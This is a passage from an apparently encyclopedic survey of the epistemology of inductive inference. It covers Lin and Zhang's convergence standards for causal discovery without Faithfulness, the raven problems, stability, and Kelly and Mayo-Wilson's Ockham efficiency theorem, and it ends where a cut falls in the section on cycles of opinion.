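Lin and Zhang combine three standards for where a method converges with three for how it converges, and arrange the nine combinations in a lattice. In the table, the standards become stricter towards the top and the right.

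| | No uniformity required | Adherent local uniformity | Global uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Almost everywhere, on a maximal domain | achievable | achievable | impossible |
| Almost everywhere | achievable | achievable | impossible |

The middle standard is the highest achievable. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2020) proves the general theorem, which covers any finite set of two or more variables that each take finitely many values. The theorem assumes only the Markov condition and independent observations from a fixed distribution, and it treats graphs that imply the same independences as the same answer.

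According to the theorem, no method converges everywhere, but some method converges almost everywhere, on a maximal domain and with adherent local uniformity. Every method with these properties converges in all faithful states and fails to converge in every unfaithful state that has the same distribution as a faithful one.

Lin and Zhang thus prove that any method that achieves the best combination must return "B" in the long run when exercise and weight are uncorrelated, just as it would if it assumed Faithfulness, as researchers usually do. The theorem doesn't make Faithfulness any more likely, though. If A is true and the effects cancel, such a method gives the doctor the wrong advice about dieting however much data there is. The theorem shows only that no method could be right in that state without falling short of the middle standard.

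### Why a method must give up the cancelling states

The proof uses only two of the three requirements. Convergence almost everywhere makes the method's domain of convergence dense, meaning that the method converges somewhere in every open region. Adherent local uniformity makes the domain open, because a method that converges in a state must also converge throughout some ball around it. Suppose, for contradiction, that a method meets both requirements and converges in a cancelling state s₀ with chances 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8.

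Because its domain of convergence is open, the method converges to "A" in every state of A within some distance of s₀, say 0.01. Replacing graph A with B while keeping the same distribution gives the twin state s₁, in which B is true. The method fails in s₁, but this is not yet a contradiction, since a method that converges almost everywhere may fail in isolated states.

Because the domain is dense, the method must converge in some state of B within 0.01 of s₁. Call this state s₂, and suppose its chances are 0.5, 0.76 and 0.885, which satisfy the equation of the plane. Its total variation distance from s₁ is 0.008. In s₂ the method converges to "B", which is true there.

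Finally, let s₃ be the state with the same distribution as s₂ but with graph A instead of B. It is another cancelling state, and its distance from s₀ is also 0.008. Because the data have the same distribution in both states, the method also converges to "B" in s₃. But s₃ is a state of A within 0.01 of s₀, and the method was supposed to converge to "A" in all such states. So no method that meets both requirements converges in s₀. The argument works for any distance in place of 0.01.

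The reverse argument, which would force a method to give up the states of B, fails. Suppose a method converges in s₁. Near the twin s₀ there must be states of A where the method converges to "A", but they can all lie off the plane. X and Z are dependent in those states, so no state of B has the same distribution, and the last step, replacing the graph, does not give a possible state. The requirements therefore favour B over A because B is compatible with fewer distributions. Lin treats this as a kind of Ockham's razor, justified by what it takes to converge to the truth rather than by any belief that the world is simple.

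These two requirements determine where a method must give up convergence, but they don't require it to converge in the faithful states. For that, we must also require its domain of convergence to be maximal. Suppose a method meets the first two requirements but fails to converge in s₁ as well as s₀. A better method tests all the possible independences among the three variables, returns "B" if the tests accept exactly those that hold in s₁, and otherwise returns whatever the old method does.

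The new method converges wherever the old one did, because the only states with the same independences as s₁ are the other states of B and the cancelling states of A, and the old method could not converge in any of the cancelling states. The new method also converges in s₁, so the old method's domain was not maximal.

### A method that meets the standard

Proving that some method meets the middle standard takes more work. Lin and Zhang construct such a method from tests of conditional independence and an ordered list of answers.

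The test of whether U and V are independent given W sums |P(u,v,w)P(w) − P(u,w)P(v,w)| over all combinations of values, using observed frequencies in place of the probabilities. With the true probabilities, the sum is zero exactly when U and V are independent given W. The test accepts independence if the sum is below n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for n = 10,000 observations and about 0.03 for a million.

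If independence holds, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2^k e^(−√n/32), where k is the number of combinations of values. For three variables with two values each, k is 8, and the bound falls below 5% at about 75,000 observations, whatever the true distribution. If independence fails, no single bound holds for all distributions, because the dependence may be arbitrarily weak. But each such distribution has a bound that also holds for all distributions close to it. Both kinds of bound have a finite sum over all sample sizes, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the tests are strongly consistent.

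The test is designed for the proof and can need many observations in practice. When Z is 1 with probability 0.70 or 0.75, depending on X, the sum for X and Z is about 0.05. The test therefore usually accepts independence until n^(−1/4) falls below 0.05, which takes 160,000 observations.

Lin and Zhang adapted Györfi and Walk's 2012 test. The mistake that Neykov and colleagues found in the earlier proof does not matter here, because the bounds for variables with finitely many values follow directly from Hoeffding's inequality.

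The list contains all the possible answers, ordered so that a graph comes before any graph that implies only some of the same independences. With three variables there are eleven answers. The graph without arrows comes first, then the three answers with one link, then the six with two links, and finally the one that links every pair. The method returns the first answer whose implied independences have all passed their tests. In a typical state of B, the tests accept only that X and Z are independent, and the method returns "B". In a typical state of A, no independence passes, so the method reaches the end of the list and returns "A".

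This rule also achieves adherent local uniformity. If the probabilities change slightly while the graph stays the same, the independences that the graph implies still hold, and any dependences between variables remain. At most, some coincidental independences disappear. The method's answer stays the same because every answer higher on the list requires some independence that already failed and still fails.

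### States where the choice is free

The theorem does not specify what a method should do in unfaithful states that share their distribution with no faithful one. A stronger version covers these states using Judea Pearl's Minimality condition. A state is minimal if no other graph that fits its distribution implies all the independences that its own graph does, plus at least one more. The cancelling states of A are not minimal, because B fits the same distribution and also implies that X and Z are independent.

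A method that meets the middle standard must fail to converge in every state that is not minimal. It must converge in every minimal state whose distribution has no other minimal graph, ignoring graphs that count as the same answer. The states where it must converge include all the faithful states and some unfaithful ones. In the remaining minimal states, some methods that meet the standard converge and others do not.

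The example of the lamp that lights whenever two fair coins land differently is a case of free choice. In one graph that fits, both coins are causes of the lamp. In another, the lamp and the first coin are causes of the second coin, and in a third, the lamp and the second coin are causes of the first. All three are minimal, and each implies that a different pair is independent. The method described above returns whichever comes first on its list. A method can therefore meet Lin and Zhang's standard and still return, however many times the coins are tossed, a graph in which the lamp helps to cause how one of them lands. An inquirer needs other knowledge to rule this out, such as that the coins land before the lamp lights.

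In an earlier preprint, Lin and Zhang proved the same division of states but presented it as a justification of Minimality, with convergence in all faithful states as a secondary result. They required almost sure convergence instead of convergence in probability, and they measured closeness separately within each answer.

The preprint also shows that if a method meets the standard by using strongly consistent tests, then with probability one the method and its tests eventually accept statements that together entail the Minimality condition. This happens even if the condition is false. In s₀, for example, the tests accept that X and Z are independent, the method returns "B", and B is minimal for such data.

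Lin and Zhang's other result uses an assumption they call Quasi-faithfulness, that some graph, not necessarily the true one, is faithful to the distribution. Data can test this assumption because it is not about causes. The lamp example violates it, since no graph implies all three independences without implying more. The diet example satisfies it, because B is faithful to the data. Lin and Zhang prove that, if Quasi-faithfulness holds, the methods that meet the middle standard converge in exactly the faithful states. An inquirer could therefore assume only the testable part of Faithfulness and still have reason to use a method designed for the full assumption.

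### Continuous variables

The argument from s₀ to s₃ doesn't depend on how many values the variables can take, so for continuous variables too, a method whose domain of convergence is dense and open must fail in every state that is not minimal. Such a method can still converge almost everywhere. *Nonparametric Bayesian networks are typically faithful* (2024) shows that, with no restriction on the form of the distributions, those faithful to a given graph form a dense open set among those that satisfy the Markov condition with it, so the unfaithful ones are nowhere dense.

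However, Lin and Zhang's construction of a successful method needs consistent tests of conditional independence, and Shah and Peters's theorem showed how hard such tests are to find for continuous variables. Linear models with normal errors are an exception, because in these models two variables are conditionally independent exactly when their partial correlation is zero, which is easy to test. Lin and Zhang conjectured that their theorem extends to these models, and they were also optimistic about other kinds of variable.

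For some continuous models, the theorem is unnecessary. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that if every variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus a non-normal error, an inquirer can use data to distinguish graphs that imply the same independences. Faithfulness then matters much less, but the inquirer needs reason to believe that the equations are linear and the errors non-normal.

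By 2025, Lin thought that a general extension to continuous variables might fail. If a method could tell, in almost all states, whether Z is a common cause that accounts for all the dependence between X and Y or whether all three variables are directly linked, it could also serve as a test of conditional independence that is right in almost all states. Lin conjectures that no such test exists. If the conjecture is correct, no method can meet even the lowest standard in the lattice for continuous variables in general, and an inquirer would need a weaker standard or some assumption about the distributions.

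## Is failure on a negligible set of possibilities acceptable?

An inquirer who settles for convergence almost everywhere accepts that the method will fail in some possible states. Lin's hard raven problem illustrates this without probabilities. The question is whether all ravens are black, and the data are again observations of black ravens, nonblack ravens and things that are not ravens. This time the inquirer assumes only that ravens don't change colour, so a nonblack raven may exist but never be observed, however long the inquiry lasts. Lin calls this a Cartesian scenario because a demon like Descartes's could always hide a white raven behind the inquirer.

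The possible states are of three kinds: those in which all ravens are black, those in which some raven is not black and the inquirer eventually sees a nonblack one, and the hidden-raven states, in which some raven is not black but the inquirer never sees a nonblack one. For every state in which all ravens are black, there is a hidden-raven state with the same observations, so a method must return the same answers in both. If it settles on "yes" to the question whether all ravens are black, it is wrong forever in the hidden-raven state, and if it settles on "no", it is wrong forever in the other. So no method converges to the truth in every state.

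### Where the generalising method fails

Two states with the same true answer are close if their observations agree for a long time before they differ. A ball of "no" states therefore consists of all the "no" states whose observations begin with some finite record. Suppose the record is 5,000 black ravens. The ball contains hidden-raven states, but it also contains a smaller ball of states in which the next observation is a white raven, and none of those are hidden-raven states. Every ball likewise contains a smaller ball with no hidden-raven states, so the hidden-raven states are nowhere dense among the "no" states.

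The generalising method, which returns "yes" until a nonblack raven appears, fails only in the hidden-raven states, so it converges almost everywhere. Its domain of convergence is also maximal, because any method that converged in a hidden-raven state would fail in that state's twin. The sceptical method never answers if all ravens are black, so it does not converge almost everywhere.

But some perverse methods pass both tests. Suppose a method answers "no" as long as every observation has been a black raven, and otherwise copies the generalising method. Unlike the generalising method, it fails in the single state where all ravens are black and the inquirer observes nothing else, but converges in that state's hidden-raven twin. Its failure set is still nowhere dense and its domain is still maximal. Yet after 5,000 black ravens in a row, it answers that some raven is not black.

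### Stability

Lin excludes such methods by requiring stability. A method is stable if, in every possible state, it never abandons the true answer after giving it. It may abandon false answers any number of times, whereas a bound on retractions counts those changes too. Lin compares stability to Plato's remark in the *Meno* that true opinions are not worth much until something ties them down.

The perverse method isn't stable. After ten black ravens it returns "no", and if the next observation is a pigeon, it switches to "yes". If a white raven exists, that switch is from a true answer to a false one.

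The same thing happens to any method that converges almost everywhere but returns "no" after some record without a nonblack raven. The states that begin with this record and in which all ravens are black form a ball, so the method must converge to "yes" in at least one of them. It therefore returns "yes" after some longer record that still contains no nonblack raven. But the longer record is also possible if some raven is not black, in which case the earlier "no" was true and the method gave it up.

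A stable method that converges almost everywhere thus never returns "no" before a nonblack raven appears, so it fails in every hidden-raven state. This means it converges only in states where the generalising method also converges. If its domain of convergence is maximal, the two methods must converge in exactly the same states, so it must eventually return "yes" whenever all ravens are black. Every stable method that converges almost everywhere and on a maximal domain therefore generalises from black ravens.

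Lin places this combination in a lattice of nine modes, built like the one for causal graphs but with stability in place of adherent local uniformity. The mode above stability is perfect monotonicity, which also forbids false answers. No method for the hard raven problem can combine perfect monotonicity with convergence almost everywhere, because a method that converges almost everywhere must sometimes return "yes" and might then be wrong. Stable convergence almost everywhere on a maximal domain is therefore the highest achievable mode of the nine.

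The theorem doesn't specify when a method must start to generalise, so a method could suspend judgement for the first million observations. But once it has returned "yes", it must keep that answer until a nonblack raven appears, since "yes" may be true.

Lin also proves a more general result, in which one hypothesis counts as simpler than another if it fits only some of the data sequences that the other fits. "All ravens are black" is simpler than its negation, which fits every sequence. For any problem of this kind without random data, a method that converges almost everywhere is stable if and only if it never accepts a hypothesis when a simpler one fits the data, and keeps each hypothesis it accepts until the data contradict it.

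### Length and topology can disagree

A set of possible states can be negligible because it is nowhere dense or because it has zero volume. The cancelling states in the causal examples are negligible in both senses, but some sets are negligible in only one.

To build a nowhere dense set of length 1/2, start with the interval from 0 to 1 and remove an open interval of length 1/4 from its middle. Remove an open interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, then one of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the next four, and so on. The total length removed is 1/4 + 2/16 + 4/64 + … = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the remaining set also has length 1/2. It is nowhere dense because the pieces eventually become shorter than any given interval, so every interval contains a stretch that was removed. Mathematicians call it a fat Cantor set.

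Suppose there are two theories about a machine that makes biased coins. According to the first, a coin's chance of heads can be any number between 0 and 1. According to the second, it is always a member of the fat Cantor set. The inquirer tosses one coin to find out which theory is true. Both theories allow any chance in the set, so no method is consistent everywhere. One method returns the second theory if the proportion of heads is within the coin rule's margin of some member of the set, and the first theory otherwise. It fails only if the first theory is true and the chance is in the set. These states are nowhere dense among the states in which the first theory is true, and the method meets Lin and Zhang's middle standard.

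Every method that meets the standard fails in all of these states, for the same reason that a method must give up the cancelling states in the causal example. If the first theory is true and the machine picks the chance of heads uniformly at random, the probability of such a failure is one half. The example is artificial, and nothing like it arises for the causal graphs, because the cancelling states there satisfy polynomial equations. Still, it shows that a method can meet the highest achievable standard and have an even chance of never finding the truth.

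The opposite disagreement arises with Cover's method for deciding whether a coin's chance of heads is rational. The chances for which it fails have total length zero. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, compares such sets topologically using meagre sets, which are countable unions of nowhere dense sets. Mathematicians call a property typical if it holds everywhere outside a meagre set, and in this sense Cover's method typically fails.

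The proof considers, for each sample size n, the set of chances of heads for which the method returns "rational" with probability above 2/3 at n or at some later sample size. This set is open and contains every rational number, so its complement is nowhere dense. The method therefore returns "rational" with probability above 2/3 at infinitely many sample sizes for all chances outside a meagre set. The rational numbers are also meagre, so a typical chance of heads is irrational and the method fails for it. Measured by length, however, the method succeeds for almost every chance of heads.

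Belot explains the topological sense of "negligible" with a game in which two players take turns extending a finite record. The first player wants the infinite record to end up in a certain set, and the second wants to keep it out. The second player has a winning strategy exactly when the set is meagre. For example, if the first player wants a record with no nonblack ravens, the second can win by adding a white raven on their first turn. Whether a set is meagre depends on what could still happen after any finite record, not on how probable it is.

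Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that measure zero has a natural probabilistic meaning, since a random draw would almost surely miss such a set, but that critics object to its dependence on a choice of measure. The topological approach also depends on a choice, that of a topology. Lin does not assume that there are any chances in the hard raven problem, so volume is not available there. If there are several good definitions of "almost everywhere", Lin advises trying to satisfy all of them together. This works for causal graphs whose variables take finitely many values. It doesn't work for the coin machine, because for each chance in the fat Cantor set a method can be right about at most one of the two theories, so its failures have a total length of at least 1/2. Someone who still recommends the topological standard there needs a reason to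 prefer it to the measure-based one.

### Dividing the same states differently

Which failures are negligible also depends on how the question groups the states. Three questions about ravens, with the same possible observations, have different best standards:

| Question | True answer in a hidden-raven state | Highest achievable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Will every raven that the inquirer observes be black? | "yes" | stable convergence everywhere |
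| Are all ravens black? | "no", as when a nonblack raven appears | stable convergence almost everywhere, on a maximal domain |
| Are all ravens black, and if not, will a nonblack one ever appear? | an answer of its own | none of the nine modes |

Lin calls the third question the very hard raven problem. The states where all ravens are black and the hidden-raven states now belong to different answers, but the two groups contain exactly the same sequences of observations. A method that converges almost everywhere must converge to "all ravens are black" throughout some ball of the first group, such as all its states that begin with a particular record. It must also converge to the hidden-raven answer throughout some ball of the second group whose states begin with a longer version of that record. Any infinite sequence of observations that extends the longer record would then make the method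 converge to both answers, which is impossible.

The causal example has the same weakness. If we split the answer A into "A with exact cancellation" and "A without", the cancelling states make up a whole answer instead of a negligible part of one. They have the same distributions as the states of B, so no method converges almost everywhere.

Lin accepts this result. On this view, the very hard problem includes the challenge of the sceptic who doubts that there is an external world, and a theory of induction was never meant to answer that challenge. Recommendations hold only relative to a problem, so someone who asks the second question ought to generalise, whatever is true of someone who asks the third. But an inquirer who moves from the second question to the third loses the argument for generalising without learning anything new about ravens. Someone deciding whether to believe that all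 ravens are black may reasonably ask why the grouping should matter so much.

Some would recommend asking only the first question, since it avoids the difficulty. Lin replies that this presupposes that scientists should care only about things they will actually observe, a strict view that needs its own defence.

The choice of topology matters in a similar way. Lin mentions a definition on which negligible sets must be nowhere dense among all the states, instead of among the states for each answer separately. On that definition, a method that always returns "no" converges almost everywhere, because it fails only in the states where all ravens are black. Those states are nowhere dense among all the states, since a nonblack raven could appear after any record of black ones. Lin would require convergence almost everywhere in both senses, and the generalising method achieves it. A finer topology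 can make the standard stricter. If every state counted as far from every other, only the empty set would be nowhere dense, and convergence almost everywhere would require convergence everywhere.

### What is typical among causal models?

Ibeling and Icard define a different topology for each kind of evidence about causes. The twins in the diet example are at distance zero if the only data are passive observations, but experiments separate them. Some states differ in ways that even experiments can't reveal. Suppose half of all patients would recover if everyone took a drug, and half would recover if no one did. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. In either case, a randomised trial of any size would show a recovery rate of about 50% in both groups.

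Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened to the same patients under another treatment. Experiments settle all such questions in some cases, for instance if every treated patient recovers and no untreated patient does. But Ibeling and Icard prove that the cases where they do form a meagre set. This set therefore contains no nonempty open set, so by Genin and Kelly's correspondence between open sets and statistically verifiable hypotheses, no statistical method can verify that the true state belongs to it. This holds even if the inquirer knows the order of the variables in time and can carry out every possible experiment.

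The result shows that assuming the true state is typical does not always help the inquirer, though it is not about Faithfulness and gives no reason to think that cancelling states are common. In a typical state, Lin and Zhang's method identifies the causal graph as far as the observed independences allow, but experiments cannot answer every counterfactual question. Ibeling and Icard also find it reasonable to ask why someone would exclude one small set of causal models rather than another.

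### Is the best achievable standard good enough?

One objection is that the actual state may be one of the negligible ones. If there is a white raven that nobody will ever see, the generalising method is wrong forever, and no observation will reveal the mistake. Lin agrees that it would be absurd to ignore a state because it is negligible. Each state by itself forms a nowhere dense set, so by that reasoning one could ignore all of them. Lin instead argues that every method must fail somewhere, and that the three standards together determine where. Belot, in *Objectivity and Bias*, likewise holds that the lack of a guarantee of convergence does not count against an approach if no method has such a guarantee.

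This answers the charge that the generalising method is worse than its rivals. But it is not evidence that all ravens are black, because the theorem would hold even in a world full of hidden ravens.

Another objection is that an inquirer who can't converge to the truth in every possible case could suspend judgement. Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, considers this objection in discussing Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms. In Lin's simplified version, an inquirer estimates Avogadro's number, which measures how finely matter is divided, in two ways: from the random motion of pollen grains in a fluid, and from how the density of suspended particles falls with height. If atomic theory is true, the two numbers must be equal. If it is false, they may be equal or different. Measurements can show that they differ, but even perfect agreement would not rule out a coincidence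 in a world without atoms.

A cautious inquirer could reject atomic theory if the measurements rule out that the two numbers are equal, and otherwise suspend judgement. This method never converges to the truth if atoms exist. Lin proves that a method that achieves stable convergence almost everywhere on a maximal domain must accept atomic theory in the long run if it is true, and must never reject it while the measurements allow the two numbers to be equal. Such a method fails only in the states where there are no atoms but the two numbers happen to be equal, and these states form a line in a plane.

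Lin doesn't expect this to persuade anti-realists, who think that evidence never justifies belief in unobservable things like atoms. They can reply that convergence everywhere is the least that a justified method must achieve. If no method achieves it, they will suspend judgement. Lin traces the dispute to this difference over the minimum standard, and says it can't be resolved without a good argument for one standard over the other.

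Lin also presents the principle of the highest achievable standard as only a necessary condition for a method to be justified. Someone can therefore accept both the principle and the theorem and still hold that no method for the hard raven problem is justified, so the objection from suspending judgement remains.

The ranking of the modes is a value judgement too, and Lin labels it as an evaluative premise. All nine modes require at least convergence almost everywhere. The sceptical method is perfectly monotonic, because the only answer it gives is "no" after a nonblack raven has appeared, but it achieves none of the nine. If we added a tenth mode that required perfect monotonicity and nothing about where the method converges, the sceptical method would achieve it and the generalising method would not. The hard raven problem would then have two best achievable modes, neither ranked above the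 other. One could object that a method can achieve the tenth mode by never answering, so the tenth mode is hardly a way of converging to the truth. But an inquirer who cares more about avoiding error than about finding the truth has no reason to leave it out.

Some problems have no highest achievable mode, even among the original nine. In one of Belot's examples, a learner sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones one digit at a time and tries to predict the next digit. A method succeeds if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Once a method stops making mistakes, the rest of the sequence is whatever it predicts, so the digits seen up to that point determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of digits, so each method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

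As with the question of whether only finitely many ravens are nonblack, any such method can be changed to succeed on one more sequence, so no method has a maximal domain. Every method succeeds on at most a meagre set of sequences.

Lin's principle applies only if there is a highest achievable mode, and here there is none. Lin acknowledges that the correct hierarchy may contain standards that can't be ranked against each other, or may have no highest achievable standard, and says that the principle would then need revision. Lin has not yet proposed a revision, and until someone does, the principle can guide an inquirer only where everyone already agrees on which standards to count and how to rank them.

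## Where consistency can be had, is it enough?

In the easy raven problem, and for the question of whether a coin is fair, some method converges to the truth in every possible state, but too many methods do for convergence to determine which to use. Carnap raised this point in 1945 against Reichenbach's straight rule, which takes the frequency observed so far as its estimate. Carnap agreed that a rule is inferior if its estimates don't approach the true frequency, but pointed out that the estimates of infinitely many other rules do. One is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. If 8 of the first 10 balls from an urn are white, the straight rule estimates the proportion of white balls at 0.8 and Laplace's rule at 9/12, or 0.75. After 800 white balls in 1,000 draws, the estimates are 0.8 and about 0.799. Both rules converge to the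 same number, so convergence gives no reason to prefer either. Carnap thought rules should be compared by how much a person would win or lose by betting on them, but he had no exact way to do this.

Carnap's examples were sensible rules, but absurd rules converge too. Someone could estimate the proportion at 0.1 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ draws, whatever the balls look like, and use the straight rule from then on. Someone else could call every coin biased for the first 10¹⁰⁰ tosses and then apply the coin rule. Both methods are consistent, because consistency puts no condition on any particular sample size, but neither would use the data within anyone's lifetime. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, objects to defending a bias towards simple theories on the ground that it does not prevent convergence, comparing this to crediting a flat tyre with getting someone to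 work because they can repair it.

In *On vindicating induction*, Wesley Salmon tried to single out Reichenbach's rule by adding two conditions on the estimates. The normalising condition requires the estimates for the possible outcomes to be nonnegative and add up to one. Linguistic invariance requires that an estimate not depend on the words used to describe the data. Laplace's rule breaks the second condition, because it adds one imaginary draw for each kind of ball. With 8 white balls in 10 draws, its estimate for white is 9/12 if the kinds are "white" and "coloured", but 9/13 if they are "white", "red" and "blue". But the two conditions don't single out Reichenbach's rule, because a rule that reports the frequency in the first tenth of the draws and ignores the rest also meets both and converges.

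*An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) considers learners who must eventually stop making prediction errors. Whenever this is possible, a learner can do it by following a fixed order of preference over finite bodies of evidence. But the order need not put simple hypotheses first or keep the number of revisions low.

### How slowly a consistent rule can learn

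Even a sensible method that converges may need more data than anyone will collect. The sharpest results concern classification, in which a rule learns from labelled examples to predict a label from other information, such as using the words in an email to predict whether it is spam. Each distribution of examples has a lowest chance of error that any prediction could achieve. A classification rule is consistent if its expected chance of error approaches this minimum as the number of examples grows, whatever the distribution.

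Luc Devroye proved that every rule's expected error can approach the minimum as slowly as one likes. In the version given by Devroye and Lugosi (1995), for any rule and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, there is a distribution under which, at infinitely many sample sizes n, the rule's expected error exceeds the minimum by at least the n-th number in the sequence or is at least 1/2.

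A consistent rule can still learn very slowly. Suppose that each example is a whole number with a fixed label, and that the labels were chosen in advance by tossing a fair coin for each number. The labels of some numbers then give no information about the others, so no rule does better than guessing on a number that isn't in the sample. Suppose also that smaller numbers are more likely than larger ones, and that the chance of drawing a number above n is 1/(1 + log₁₀(n + 1)). A sample of n examples contains at most n different numbers, so the chance that the next number is new is at least about 1/7 after a million examples and 1/10 after a billion. Averaged over the possible labellings, every rule's chance of error is at least half that, or about 7% and 5%. Yet a rule that simply remembers the labels it has seen is consistent, because it will eventually predict almost perfectly.

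Antos and Lugosi note that many lower bounds in learning theory are weaker than Devroye's theorem, because they allow the worst distribution to change with the sample size. Under such bounds, the error could still fall exponentially fast for every single distribution. Devroye's theorem rules this out by showing that one fixed distribution is bad for the rule again and again as the sample grows. The coin rule also has no sample size that guarantees a small chance of error for every biased coin, but for any given biased coin that chance eventually falls geometrically. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, conclude that no classification rule has a rate of convergence that holds for all distributions.

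A learner can sometimes get a better guarantee by aiming only to match the best rule in a class chosen beforehand. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) prove that for every class, the best achievable rate of convergence to the best rule's error is one of four: exponential, slightly slower than exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow. The constants in these rates still depend on the unknown distribution.

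### Adding a demand on the path

According to Schulte, Salmon concluded that convergence needs to be supplemented with norms of good reasoning that do not derive from the aim of finding the truth. Schulte and Kelly instead keep that aim and add requirements for how a method reaches the truth.

Stability, the requirement that a method never abandon a true answer, is enough to rule out counterinduction in the easy raven problem. If a method that converges to the truth in every state answers "no" after n black ravens, it must eventually switch to "yes" if only black ones follow. A nonblack raven could still appear after the switch, in which case the method has abandoned a true answer. This holds however large n is, so such a method can be stable only if it never answers "no" before a nonblack raven appears.

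Stability still allows a method to suspend judgement for the first 10¹⁰⁰ ravens. We can exclude this by also requiring speed, meaning that no other method settles on the truth at least as early in every state and earlier in some. The generalising method beats the delaying method because it has the truth from the start if all ravens are black and settles on it just as early otherwise. Speed alone would not exclude counterinduction, because a method that starts with "no" has the truth from the start if a white raven is coming. Together, stability and speed leave only the generalising method. Schulte gets the same result with a limit on retractions in place of stability.

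For some questions, however, no convergent method is stable. Suppose we ask whether the number of nonblack ravens is even, knowing that it is finite. If none appears, a convergent method must eventually return "even". If one appears, it must eventually return "odd", and if a second appears, "even" again. If there are exactly two, the method may give the true answer, drop it and return to it. Kelly's standard of retracting as few times as possible can still guide the choice of method here.

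### Counting particles

Kelly explains the standard with a device that emits particles at irregular intervals. The inquirer has to say how many it will emit in total, knowing that the number is finite but not when the last particle will come.

One method returns the number of particles seen so far. Another returns "two" before seeing any, perhaps because the inquirer has a hunch. If the second method converges to the truth, a demon who controls the device can make the method change its answer three times while showing it only two particles.

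| What the inquirer has seen | Method that counts | Method that first guesses two |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | zero | two |
| nothing for a very long time | zero | zero |
| one particle, then a long silence | one | one |
| two particles, then a long silence | two | two |
| Retractions so far | 2 | 3 |

If no particle ever appeared, the true answer would be "zero", so a convergent method must eventually give that answer. The demon waits until it does, then releases a particle, and repeats this for each successive count. In the worst case, when there are k particles, the counting method retracts k times and the method that starts with "two" retracts k + 1 times. The second method does worse even when there are two particles and its first answer was true.

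Counting has the lower worst case for each number of particles taken separately, but it isn't better in every state. If two particles appear in quick succession, the method that guessed two never retracts, while the counting method may retract twice. Counting doesn't have the lower worst case overall either, because there may be any number of particles and so no limit on the retractions of either method. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, compare this with how computer scientists measure a program's running time. No program has a finite worst case over inputs of every length, so computer scientists compare worst cases among inputs of the same length.

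### The Ockham efficiency theorem

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson generalise the example from particles to effects. An effect is something that may take any length of time to appear but, once found, stays found. It may be a particle, a bend in a curve that had looked straight, or a correlation that reveals a new causal link. Each possible state has finitely many effects, and they determine the true answer.

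The complexity of a state, given the data so far, is the largest number of times the true answer could change as further effects appear on the way to that state. For the particle device, it is the number of particles still to come. An answer is as complex as the simplest state in which it is true. Ockham's razor requires the inquirer to return the uniquely simplest answer or suspend judgement. A companion principle, which Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call stalwartness, requires the inquirer to keep that answer as long as it remains the simplest.

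A method is judged at a given moment against every convergent method that has given the same answers up to then. The comparison uses the largest number of retractions each method may have to make at each level of complexity. The method is efficient if no rival has a lower maximum at any level, and it is beaten if some rival has a lower maximum at every level.

The theorem covers methods that converge to the truth and never return an answer that the data have refuted. For such a method, three conditions are equivalent: it always follows Ockham's razor and stalwartness, it is always efficient, and no rival ever beats it. The proof works as in the particle example. A demon can force any convergent method through every change of answer on the way to a state of complexity n, so the method makes at least n retractions. A method that follows the two principles never makes more than n. A method that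 returns a more complex answer too early has to come back to the simplest one first, which adds a retraction.

The theorem also assumes that each answer is true for only one set of effects and that no chain of forced changes ends early while another can go on longer. Suppose a device will emit either one red particle and nothing more, or one blue particle and possibly a second. Before anything appears, "one red" and "one blue" are equally simple, so the razor requires the inquirer to wait. An inquirer who answers "one blue" immediately will have to retract if a red particle appears. But if two blue particles appear, this inquirer retracts at most once, as does one who waited. The hasty method does worse at only one level, so no rival beats it. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson show that the assumption holds when the task is to find the degree of a polynomial law or the true causal network.

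The theorem gives an inquirer no reason to return to the razor after breaking it. Someone who has already answered "two" twice before any particle appeared will have to retract it sooner or later, so switching to "zero" now does not avoid a retraction. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore prove a second theorem, which counts late retractions as worse than early ones, so that an inquirer does best to return to the razor at once. It also does not need the assumption that each answer is true for only one set of effects.

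The results for errors are weaker, because breaking the razor adds errors in the worst case only at the lowest level of complexity. At every other level, the worst-case number of errors is unlimited for all convergent methods, as it is in the raven problem. The theorem answers Carnap's objection by narrowing the choice among convergent methods, but it does not rule out slow convergence, so even the most efficient method may be wrong for longer than anyone lives.

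### Choosing answers at random

In some games a player can lower the worst case by acting randomly. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every time to an opponent who knows it, but one who chooses each option with equal probability breaks even on average. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that an inquirer cannot gain by randomizing in this way.

Suppose that before any particle appears, a method returns "two" with probability 0.1 and "zero" with probability 0.9. If none appears, the probability of "two" must fall towards zero for the method to converge. The demon can then force the method to change its answer once for each particle, with a probability as close to one as it likes. If we count a drop of 0.1 in the probability of an answer as a tenth of a retraction, the method makes up to about k + 0.1 retractions when there are k particles.

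Randomly suspending judgement is no better. If an inquirer tosses a coin at each of the first ten stages to decide whether to answer "zero" or give no answer, then at each stage from the second onwards the chance of dropping an answer just given is one in four. The inquirer therefore makes 2.25 retractions on average, even if no particle ever appears.

### Cycles of opinion

Genin and Kelly (2015), in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, derive Ockham's razor without counting retractions or sorting states into levels. They require only that a method avoid cycles. A cycle is a sequence of answers in which each contradicts the one before and the last implies the first, such as "two, zero, one, two" in the particle example.

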